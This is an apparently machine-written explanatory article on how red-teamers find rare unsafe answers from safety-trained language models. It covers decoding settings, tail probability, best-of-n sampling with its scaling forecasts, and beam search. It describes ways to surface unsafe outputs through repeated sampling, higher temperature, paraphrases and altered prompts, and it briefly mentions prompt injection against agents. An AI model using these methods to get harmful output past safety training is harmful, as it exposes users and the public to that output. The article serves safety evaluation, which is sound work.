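# Staged search for unsafe language model outputs: expanding and pruning partial answers, compared with best-of-n sampling and beam search

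## Why a model that refuses can still produce an unsafe answer

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. It usually chooses each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and the models refuse a typical harmful request nearly every time. Staged search looks for the rare answers in which a model that normally refuses does what the request asks. It generates many short beginnings of answers to one request, extends them, discards most of them and finishes the few that remain.

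### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Its vocabulary is fixed and usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for each token, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. A separate routine, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats until the decoder picks a special token that ends the answer.

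If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is a number that the operator chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Call the tokens A, B, C and D.

| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
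| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Greedy decoding always takes A. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a higher temperature gives less likely tokens a better chance. Two rules can shorten the list of candidate tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities, so with k = 2 at temperature 1, A gets 75.9% and B gets 24.1%. Top-p keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps A, B and C, which together hold about 98%. With p = 0.6, it keeps only A, so sampling at that step gives the same result as greedy decoding. Together, these rules are called the decoding settings. Nobody derives them from first principles. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes temperature as chosen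 by ad hoc experiment for each application.

Now suppose that A, B and C each open a refusal and that only D opens an unsafe answer. Greedy decoding never produces the unsafe answer. Sampling picks D about once in fifty tries at temperature 1, about once in thirteen at temperature 2, and less than once in a thousand at temperature 0.5. With top-k at 3, or top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, it never picks D. The softmax gives every token some probability, however low its score, so training that lowers D's score only makes the unsafe opening rarer, and only the decoder's cut-offs rule it out.

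Safety is therefore a property of a model and its decoding settings together, and default settings vary considerably between models. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) lists defaults ranging from top-p 0.6 at temperature 0.9 for Vicuna v1.5, an older open model, to top-p 0.95 with top-k 64 at temperature 1.0 for Google's Gemma 3.

### The tree of possible answers

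One prompt and a long series of choices make a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch is a token, and each path that runs to an end token is one complete answer. A partial answer, or prefix, is a path that stops earlier. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it:

P(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The tree of possible answers grows very fast. Lin and colleagues, who search it with BOA, a best-first search guided by a harm score, calculate that with top-k set to 10, there are 10²⁰ paths after 20 tokens. With no cut-off and a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal calculate about 10⁹⁴ paths for the same length.

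These figures somewhat overstate the practical difficulty, since only a few tokens are likely at most steps. Lin and colleagues found an average of about 2.3 eligible tokens per step on Llama 3.1 8B (an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters), using default settings and a minimum probability for the whole path. But even 2.3 choices per step produce roughly twenty million paths after 20 tokens, and a full answer can run to hundreds of tokens, so checking every path is impractical.

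### Refusals and the unsafe probability

The two main forms of safety training are supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it learns from a reward that reflects people's preferences. Both move probability away from unsafe paths and towards refusals. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026), which introduced the staged search PDPS, describes the result as suppression, meaning that the unsafe paths are still in the tree but have little probability.

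The unsafe probability of a prompt, ρ, is the chance that one sampled answer is unsafe, which equals the sum of the probabilities of all the unsafe answers. It depends on the prompt and the decoding settings. A tester who draws one answer from a prompt with ρ = 0.0001 will almost certainly see a refusal, but the chance of at least one unsafe answer rises with more draws. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a deployed model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produces on average one harmful answer a day.

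The same paper shows most clearly that small but non-zero values of ρ are common. Angell and colleagues asked five small open-weight models 313 harmful questions, with no attack wording. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave one greedy answer to each. When it gave 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1, it produced at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

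A refusal can change within twenty runs of the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator) at each, and sorted the answers into refusal, partial compliance and compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed category at least once in the twenty runs. These figures overstate the danger, because a move from refusal to a heavily hedged answer counts as a change, and the changes were concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether complying does any harm. Requests about self-harm were the most stable. Even under greedy decoding, where every run should give the same answer, 5% to 12% of prompts changed category. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the program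 that assigned the categories.

### Harm judges and the attack success rate

That program is a harm judge. Every experiment in this field depends on one, since no team can read millions of answers. The crudest judge searches for a list of refusal phrases and labels an answer unsafe if it finds none. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples, or general language models with written grading instructions.

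The usual summary of a judge's verdicts is the attack success rate: the share of test prompts for which a method finds at least one unsafe answer. For M prompts with n answers each,

attack success rate = (number of prompts with at least one of n answers judged unsafe) / M

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, use the phrase differently, to mean the proportion of failed responses among all the inputs sent. The two rates can be far apart. If ten prompts get 100 answers each, and five of the prompts yield one unsafe answer each, the rate is 50% by prompt but 0.5% by answer. Counting by prompt is right for a search, since the aim is to find a failure if there is one, but the resulting rate means little without the value of n.

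It also means little unless the judge is named. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight published judges the same set of answers, which two Llama models had produced under an automated attack. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 unsafe. Three of the judges, all GPT-4o with different instructions, each made between 22 and 32 mistakes. The other five compare with the hand labels as follows.

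| Judge | Unsafe answers missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 9 | 8 |

The choice of judge could change which model looked safer. The two models were about equal by the human labels, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama 3), mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2), mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that one person's labels are weak ground truth, but flagging a refusal as unsafe is clearly an error.

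A judge's error rate also varies from study to study. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested the same HarmBench classifier on 300 examples, including many harmless ones that resembled harmful ones, and the classifier wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless examples. Its false alarm rate was 0.6% on the answers that Wan and colleagues collected.

False alarms are the more dangerous error for a search, because a single one makes a prompt count as a success. If a judge has an independent 0.6% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, it will flag at least one of 64 harmless answers to a prompt about a third of the time. Judges probably flag plain refusals much less often than that. For 82% of the questions put to Olmo, the judge in the experiment by Angell and colleagues flagged none of 10,000 answers. If its errors were spread evenly over the questions, it cannot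 have wrongly flagged much more than two in 100,000 refusals.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each at temperature 0.8. Judging the answers with a list of refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model with grading instructions gave 50%. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text with words from the request scattered through it. A search that looks for unusual answers will probably collect more of these than plain sampling, so its results should be judged more strictly and partly read by hand.

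### Searching over prompts and searching over answers

Most work on breaking safety training varies the prompt. Chao and colleagues formally define the task as finding a prompt P for which a judge classifies the model's answer as unsafe. Some methods compute a string of tokens to append to the request; others have a second language model rewrite the request over several rounds. The tester usually looks at one or a few answers per prompt.

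Answer search, the subject here, keeps the prompt fixed and varies the answer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that fixing the prompt isolates the problem of finding rare outputs. It is also useful in practice, because searching over answers to a plain request shows what could happen to anyone who sends it, given enough traffic, whereas a prompt search shows what a determined adversary can get out of a model.

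In practice, the effect of altering a prompt gets mixed up with the effect of sampling more answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested one rewriting attack that was allowed up to 25 answers per request, so some of its success may come from the repeated tries. They recommend giving the unaltered request the same number of tries as a baseline. Hajra and colleagues report that altering the prompt and searching its answers together uncovers a wider range of failures than either does alone.

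### The test sets

The experiments draw their harmful requests from a handful of public collections.

- **AdvBench** (2023) has 520 requests, enough of them near-duplicates that many researchers use a subset of 50, and it was the most reused collection among the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed.
- **MaliciousInstruct** (2023) comes from a study by Huang and colleagues of how far decoding settings alone can undo safety training.
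- **HarmBench**, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues presented in *HarmBench* (2024), is a broad collection with its own classifier, and its first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models.
- **JailbreakBench** (2024) has 100 misuse requests in ten categories, each with a harmless request on the same topic as a check against models that refuse everything.
- **StrongREJECT**, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) by Souly, Lu and colleagues, asks detailed questions with checkable answers, and its judge scores both the willingness to answer and the usefulness of what comes out.

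The collections overlap. JailbreakBench took 18% of its requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so good results on all three are weaker evidence for a method than good results on three independent collections would be.

### Three ways to search the answers

Best-of-n sampling draws n complete answers independently and succeeds if at least one is unsafe. Beam search extends several partial answers token by token and keeps a fixed number of the most probable ones under the model at each step. Staged search starts with many short partial answers, extends them one block of tokens at a time, keeps fewer after each block, and completes only those that remain.

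## Best-of-n sampling: how success grows with the number of answers

In best-of-n sampling, each of the n answers is unsafe with probability ρ and safe with probability 1 − ρ. The draws are independent, so the chance that all n answers are safe is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. Everything else counts as a success:

P(at least one unsafe answer) = 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ

Take a prompt with ρ = 0.002, which gets one unsafe answer in 500 on average.

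| Answers drawn (n) | All safe | At least one unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| 64 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 1,024 | 12.9% | 87.1% |

As long as n × ρ is small, the chance of success is close to n × ρ, and doubling n nearly doubles it. After that, the curve flattens. A 50% chance of success takes 347 answers, and 95% takes 1,497. For a prompt with a tenth of this ρ, both figures are about ten times as large. Doubling n squares the chance of failure, so 12.9% after 1,024 answers becomes 1.7% after 2,048.

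### When ρ varies from prompt to prompt

The attack success rate averages this chance over many prompts, and the average grows more slowly than the formula would suggest for a prompt with the average ρ. A Beta distribution shows why. It is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two shape parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / (α + β). When α is below 1, many prompts have a ρ close to zero and a few have a much larger one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the average chance that all n answers are safe:

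Γ(α + β) Γ(β + n) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + n))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 1, the expression simplifies to β / (β + n). The next table gives the attack success rate for three sets of prompts, each with a mean ρ of 0.002.

| n | Every prompt at 0.002 | α = 1, β = 499 | α = 0.2, β = 99.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 64 | 12.0% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
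| 1,024 | 87.1% | 67.2% | 38.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95.2% | 60.3% |

In the set with α = 0.2, about one prompt in twenty has a ρ above 1%, while the median ρ is about 0.02%, a tenth of the mean. The vulnerable prompts produce unsafe answers early, and most later draws go to prompts that almost never produce one. Reaching a 95% success rate takes 1,497 answers per prompt when every ρ is equal, about 9,500 when α = 1, and over 300 million when α = 0.2.

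At large n, the share of prompts without an unsafe answer shrinks as a power law, in proportion to n^(−α). With α = 0.2, doubling n multiplies that share by 0.87 instead of squaring it. So two models with the same success rate at n = 1 can have very different success rates at n = 1,000.

### Ten thousand answers to each question

Angell and colleagues showed this unevenness by putting 313 questions from StrongREJECT to five models and collecting 10,000 answers to each. Their judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. The table gives the share of questions with at least one harmful answer.

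| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If every question had a ρ of 1.6% on Llama 3.1 8B, 400 answers to each would leave fewer than one of the 313 questions without a harmful answer. After 10,000 answers to each, about 81 questions still had none. The comparison is rough because a greedy answer is not a random draw, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that difference.

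The number of answers sampled per question also changed which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer questions harmfully than Qwen2.5 7B at smaller numbers of answers, but more beyond 1,000 answers per question. Compared with Qwen, Llama probably has fewer questions that get a harmful answer within a few attempts, and also fewer that almost never get one. Which ordering matters depends on how often users will send such questions.

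### Temperature and top-p

Hajra and colleagues varied the decoding settings as well as n. They tested Qwen2.5 7B on 100 prompts each from HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. They first raised n with temperature and top-p both at 1. Then they held n at 64 and raised the temperature with top-p at 1, then top-p with the temperature at 1. The attack success rate rose in all three series on all four test sets. Hajra and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from how much of the tail a tester covers, not from any particular setting.

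The rise with n follows from probability and would appear on any model that can fail. The other two results are empirical findings, since nothing guarantees them. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, but those tokens can lead to nonsense, or to refusals on a prompt whose most likely answer is unsafe.

For a rare failure, doubling ρ raises the chance of success as much as doubling n. On the example prompt, either change raises it from 12.0% to 22.6% at 64 answers. Doubling ρ by raising the temperature uses no extra tokens, but a failure found at a high temperature may be much rarer at the temperature users get. Hajra and colleagues also warn that very high temperatures make answers incoherent.

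How far ρ moves with temperature is the subject of one part of a model by Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, which borrows from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers:

ρ = exp(−a − b / T)

Here T is the temperature, a is the part of the barrier that doesn't depend on temperature, and b is the part that higher temperatures make easier to cross. If a prompt has ρ = 0.002 at temperature 1 and a = 2.1, roughly the average for Qwen2.5 7B, the formula gives about 0.008 at temperature 1.5. Biroli fitted the formula at temperature 1 and used it to forecast success on 100 prompts at four other temperatures. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature affects the whole barrier.

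### New answers or new prompts

Some papers use the name best-of-n for a different procedure. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) describes an attack that randomly alters the characters of the request before sampling each answer. Each attempt therefore uses a new prompt, with its own probability of an unsafe answer.

Biroli keeps the two numbers apart, with N altered versions of a request and M answers to each. If p is the unsafe probability of one altered version, then

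P(at least one unsafe answer) = 1 − [average of (1 − p)^M over the alterations]^N

Suppose that one altered version in 100 has p = 0.2 and the others never fail, so the average is again 0.002. Drawing one answer to each of 64 versions succeeds 12.0% of the time. Drawing all 64 answers to a single version succeeds only 1.0% of the time, because 99 in 100 versions never fail. In Biroli's fits, extra answers to one version at first help as much as new versions, but they start to help less at around six answers for Qwen2.5 3B and eight or nine for Qwen2.5 7B.

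Rewording a question can change ρ greatly, even when the new wording isn't meant to trick the tested model. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 questions, and estimated each ρ by importance sampling. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B had a ρ of about one in eight million, but the paraphrase with the highest ρ reached 0.28. At those rates, ten thousand answers to the original question would almost certainly include no harmful one, while three answers to the paraphrase would include at least one more often than not. A low success rate from resampling one wording therefore doesn't show that the rate is low for other wordings of the same request.

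### Draws that only look different

The formula also requires the n draws to be separate attempts, and a mistake in the set-up can break that condition without anyone noticing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found such a mistake in their own experiment. One of their attacks turned each request into a fixed string, and the tested model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the hundred draws per request were one attempt repeated, with small differences caused by how the server grouped its work. Every stored answer did come from the model, so reading the answers would not have revealed the fault. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

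As a check, they recommend counting the distinct answers to each request, dividing by the number of draws, and taking the median over requests. This median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main repeated runs. A low value is only a reason to look closer, because a filter that blocks a request returns the same canned refusal each time, and a model that nearly always refuses may produce the same short sentence on many draws.

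Once the draws are sound, a tester can compute the success rate at every smaller n from the same data. If k of M stored answers are unsafe, the chance that a random subset of n contains at least one of them is

1 − C(M − k, n) / C(M, n)

where C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n answers from M. With 2 unsafe answers in 100, this gives 87.3% at n = 64. Putting the observed rate of 2% into the best-of-n formula gives 72.6%. The subset formula is the better estimate when n is no larger than M, and it cannot go beyond M at all.

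### The dispute over the growth law

Going beyond M means assuming something about the prompts that have not failed yet. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, started from a puzzle in the data of Hughes and colleagues, who had attacked Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B with altered versions of 159 HarmBench prompts. On each prompt, the chance of missing fell exponentially, as the best-of-n formula requires. But the average over prompts followed a power law on most of the models:

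−log(attack success rate) ≈ c × n^(−b)

When success is close to 100%, the left side is nearly the share of prompts the attack has not yet broken. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this law appears exactly when the density of prompts near ρ = 0 behaves like ρ^(b − 1). A Beta distribution has that shape, with b equal to α. The theorem also accounts for the exception, Llama 3 8B. The attack broke every prompt within the budget, so there was no group of prompts with a tiny ρ to slow the average, and success rose faster than a power law.

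Feng and colleagues turned the Beta distribution into a forecasting method. The obvious forecast puts each prompt's observed rate into the best-of-n formula, and it comes out too low. A prompt with ρ = 0.002 shows no unsafe answer in 100 draws 82% of the time. The obvious forecast then treats it as a prompt that can never fail, although its real chance of failing within 1,000 draws is 86%. Feng and colleagues instead fit α and β to the counts for all prompts together, so that a prompt with no failures counts as evidence of a low ρ and not of a zero. They then extend the measured success rate from n to a larger N:

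success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n / N)^α

With 70% success at 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 88%. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a smaller α means slower growth, although they state the opposite at one point.

They tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Its forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and about six at worst, while the obvious method was off by 12.04 on average. Forecasts are useful because the ranking of attacks can change with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to characters did worse than a trained attack model at one attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

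Biroli disputes the power law itself, proposing that −log ρ follows a bell curve across prompts. This leaves fewer prompts at extremely small ρ than any Beta distribution does, so the exponent keeps rising slowly with N. Biroli tested this on 400 AdvBench prompts, altering each by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the words. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Under a Beta distribution, the exponent also rises at first but then levels off at α, which Biroli did not observe.

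Biroli used data on up to 100 altered versions of each prompt to forecast the share of prompts for which up to 10,000 versions would all fail. On Qwen2.5 7B, Biroli's forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with nearly 2 for the Beta forecast. On Qwen2.5 3B, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

At the largest N, the measured curve bent away from both forecasts and fell exponentially. Halder and colleagues had reported such a bend earlier in 2026 as a change in the law the curve follows. Biroli attributes it to the size of the test set. Once all the other prompts have failed, the average follows the hardest prompt, and the curve for any single prompt is exponential. When Biroli took random subsets of the prompts, the bend came later in larger subsets, which is good evidence for this explanation.

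Biroli's main harm judge was poor. In a blind human check, only 14% of the answers it flagged on Qwen2.5 3B were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. But Biroli's forecasts also beat the Beta forecasts with the HarmBench labels, and with labels that required both judges to agree, so the result does not depend on the main judge.

Schaeffer and colleagues and Biroli agree on the mathematics but disagree about prompts whose ρ hardly anyone can measure. Whether ρ is one in a million or one in a billion, 10,000 draws usually produce no unsafe answer. The Beta method is accurate enough for a tenfold extrapolation but probably understates the danger for a hundredfold one. The forecasts by Feng and colleagues for 1,000 attempts already tended to be too low, with nine of the twelve below the actual result and only two above it.

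All of these jailbreaking tests used altered prompts. The closest evidence for resampling answers to an unchanged prompt comes from mathematics, where Schaeffer and colleagues found the same power law when small models repeatedly attempted 128 fixed problems. Resampled answers to harmful requests probably behave similarly, though the exponent could be quite different.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

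Papers disagree on how to count success over several attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that if one success in many tries is enough, anyone can raise any attack's success rate by sampling more. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt only if repeated evaluations all succeed, so its success rate falls as the number of evaluations rises from one to ten. This is a sensible measure of an attack's reliability but the wrong one for a search for rare failures, because it excludes prompts that produce an unsafe output only once in a thousand tries.

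Developers mostly publish a single attack success rate. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in spring 2026, only Anthropic's gave rates for several numbers of attempts. Those figures cover prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (safety document) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the following attack success rates on an outside benchmark.

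| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The benchmark contains 1,804 different attacks, so these attempts are closer to altered prompts than to resampled answers. They still allow a test of whether one shared probability could explain the growth. Three other results cover more attempts. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark with up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 working in a graphical interface.

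| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected with one shared probability | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, outside benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.5, outside benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% |

Observed success is lower in every row, as expected when some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Success also depends on the system around the model. In the September card, the same coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts and in 27 of 40 scenarios, up from 13 scenarios. However, that test included requests that Anthropic's filters had redirected to an older model.

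For harmful requests, the same average over single answers can correspond to very different risks under repeated sampling. In the September card, 99.30% of answers from Fable 5.1 were harmless on single requests that may signal suicide or self-harm, without a system prompt. At n = 64, the attack success rate would be 0.7% if the other 0.70% of answers came from a few prompts that fail every time while the rest never fail, but 36% if every prompt fails about once in 143 tries.

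## Beam search and diverse beam search: keeping the likeliest partial answers

Best-of-n sampling samples paths through the tree at random, whereas beam search ranks the paths and follows only the most likely ones. Beam search is one of several methods that look for the single most probable answer, which Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) call maximum a posteriori decoding in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*. The simplest of these methods, greedy decoding, can miss the most probable answer because a slightly less likely first token may lead to much likelier continuations. Beam search reduces that risk by keeping several partial answers at once. The number it keeps is called the beam width.

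### The algorithm

The probability of a long path is tiny, so the program adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities:

score = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

No term is above zero, and a score closer to zero means a likelier partial answer. Each step of the search has three parts.

1. Run the model on every partial answer in the beam to get its next-token distribution.
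2. Extend each partial answer by every token in the vocabulary, and add the new token's log probability to the score.
3. Sort all the extended partial answers by score and keep the best ones, up to the beam width.

With a width of 16 and a vocabulary of 50,000, a step ranks 800,000 candidates and keeps 16. Ranking takes little compute compared with running the model, so the search uses about as much compute as sampling 16 answers of the same length. Shaham and Levy (2021) explain in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* that an answer that reaches the end token keeps its score and stays in the beam until enough better candidates push it out. The search stops when every answer in the beam has finished or the length limit is reached.

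This procedure is deterministic, so repeating the search gives the same answers. A tester who wants to see more answers has to widen the beam.

### A refusal and an unsafe answer in the same beam

Take the toy vocabulary again at temperature 1, where A, B and C open refusals and D opens an unsafe answer.

| First token | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 63.7% | −0.45 |
| B | 20.2% | −1.60 |
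| C | 14.2% | −1.95 |
| D | 1.9% | −3.95 |

A beam of width 2 keeps A and B and drops the unsafe opening after one step. Beam search never returns to a partial answer it has dropped, so the unsafe opening is lost regardless of what would have followed it.

A beam of width 4 keeps all four openings. Suppose the next token after A, B or C is X with probability 60%, Y with probability 30% or Z with probability 10%, and the next token after D is X with probability 95%. The ten most likely two-token partial answers are then as follows:

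| Rank | Partial answer | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A X | 38.2% | −0.96 |
| 2 | A Y | 19.1% | −1.66 |
| 3 | B X | 12.1% | −2.11 |
| 4 | C X | 8.5% | −2.46 |
| 5 | A Z | 6.4% | −2.75 |
| 6 | B Y | 6.1% | −2.81 |
| 7 | C Y | 4.3% | −3.16 |
| 8 | B Z | 2.0% | −3.90 |
| 9 | **D X** | 1.8% | −4.00 |
| 10 | C Z | 1.4% | −4.25 |

By the second step, each refusal has split into several wordings, and most of them outrank the unsafe partial answer. It is now ninth, so the beam of four drops it. Keeping it requires a width of 4 at the first step and 9 at the second, even though X was almost certain to follow D.

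A beam of width 1/q always keeps a partial answer with probability q. This is because the probabilities of partial answers of the same length add up to no more than one, so at most 1/q of them can have a probability of q or more. For D X, this width is 55, although 9 is enough here. A width of 55 compares well with sampling for finding one particular path, since 55 random draws would include D X only 64% of the time.

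### Many wordings, each of them unlikely

But an unsafe answer can usually be worded in many ways. Each sampled answer is unsafe with probability ρ, the combined probability of all these wordings, while beam search ranks each path by its own probability. Suppose ρ is 2%, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings with a probability of 0.002% each. Best-of-n sampling with 64 answers finds at least one of them 72.6% of the time. A beam of width 64 finds none if there are 64 refusals with a probability above 0.002% each, and the remaining 98% could be shared among tens of thousands of such refusals.

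Length makes this worse because a finished refusal keeps its score, while the score of a longer answer falls with nearly every token. Lin and colleagues found that refusals by Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 23 tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.8, a refusal of that length would have a total probability of 0.6%, and a 300-token unsafe answer would have a total probability of about 10⁻²⁹. Some versions of beam search divide the score by the length to offset this, but that can't bring back an unsafe opening that the search dropped at the first step.

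Widening the beam can make outputs worse. On English-to-French translation, Shaham and Levy measured a quality score of 40.8 at width 4, 38.7 at width 80 and 11.8 at width 320. Earlier researchers had found that translation models often give their highest probability to an empty output, which a narrow beam usually misses. This happens because a short output has fewer probabilities to multiply. Chat models may not share that flaw, but a wide beam favours short refusals for the same reason.

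Shaham and Levy also tried varying the beam's width by applying the top-p rule to partial answers rather than single tokens. This did no better than a fixed-width beam on translation and summarisation. It would work badly in a search for rare failures, because the beam gets narrower as the model becomes more likely to refuse. With p = 0.9, it would drop D at the first step of the example.

### Where the ranking helps

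The same ranking works well for text that a model is likely to produce. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find passages that a model has memorised from its training data. Given the words that come before a passage in *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation 14.3% of the time. A path like that ranks near the top at every step, so a beam of about 20 usually keeps it. Adding up the probabilities of the matching paths gives a lower bound on the risk of extraction. Safety training, however, lowers the rank of unsafe answers, often from the first token.

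Beam search also does well on short answers. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, compared ten sampled answers with a beam of ten as ways to measure how sure a model is of a factual answer. When answers were two to four tokens long, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one, while every answer in a beam is distinct. The beam gave a better measure on short answers, but its advantage almost vanished at about seven tokens. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that the beam is guaranteed to be more accurate if its ten answers hold over 84% of the total probability. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions they checked met that condition, and long, detailed answers to harmful requests will hardly ever meet it.

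### Diverse beam search

In the example, a beam of width 2 ends the second step with A X and A Y, two versions of the same refusal. In *Diverse Beam Search*, Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) saw the same pattern in image captions. Most of the finished captions grew from a single high-scoring partial caption and differed only slightly. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) attributes the overlap to the fact that beam search scores each candidate separately, and proposes scoring the whole set together and rewarding differences in wording.

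Vijayakumar and colleagues chose a cheaper remedy. They split the beam into groups, which take turns at each token position. The first group does ordinary beam search. Each later group subtracts a penalty from any token that earlier groups have already chosen at that position:

adjusted score = score − λ × (times that earlier groups chose this token at this position)

The number λ is the diversity penalty. Each earlier use multiplies the token's probability by e^(−λ), which is 0.37 when λ is 1.

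If each group holds one partial answer and λ is 1, the first group takes A. The second also takes A, since its adjusted score of −1.45 still beats −1.60 for B. The third takes B and the fourth takes C. The tenth or eleventh group takes D, the unsafe opening, depending on how the program breaks a tie. That group then extends only its own partial answer, so the refusals can't displace the unsafe opening as they can in ordinary beam search.

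But the penalty also applies at every later position, regardless of the tokens that came before. When D's group chooses its second token, four earlier groups have used X in their refusals. X has a 95% probability of following D, but its adjusted score is −4.05, so any unused token with a probability of 2% would replace it. An unsafe answer can survive the first step and then become incoherent. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that penalties between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well on most of their tasks and that much higher ones produced ungrammatical text.

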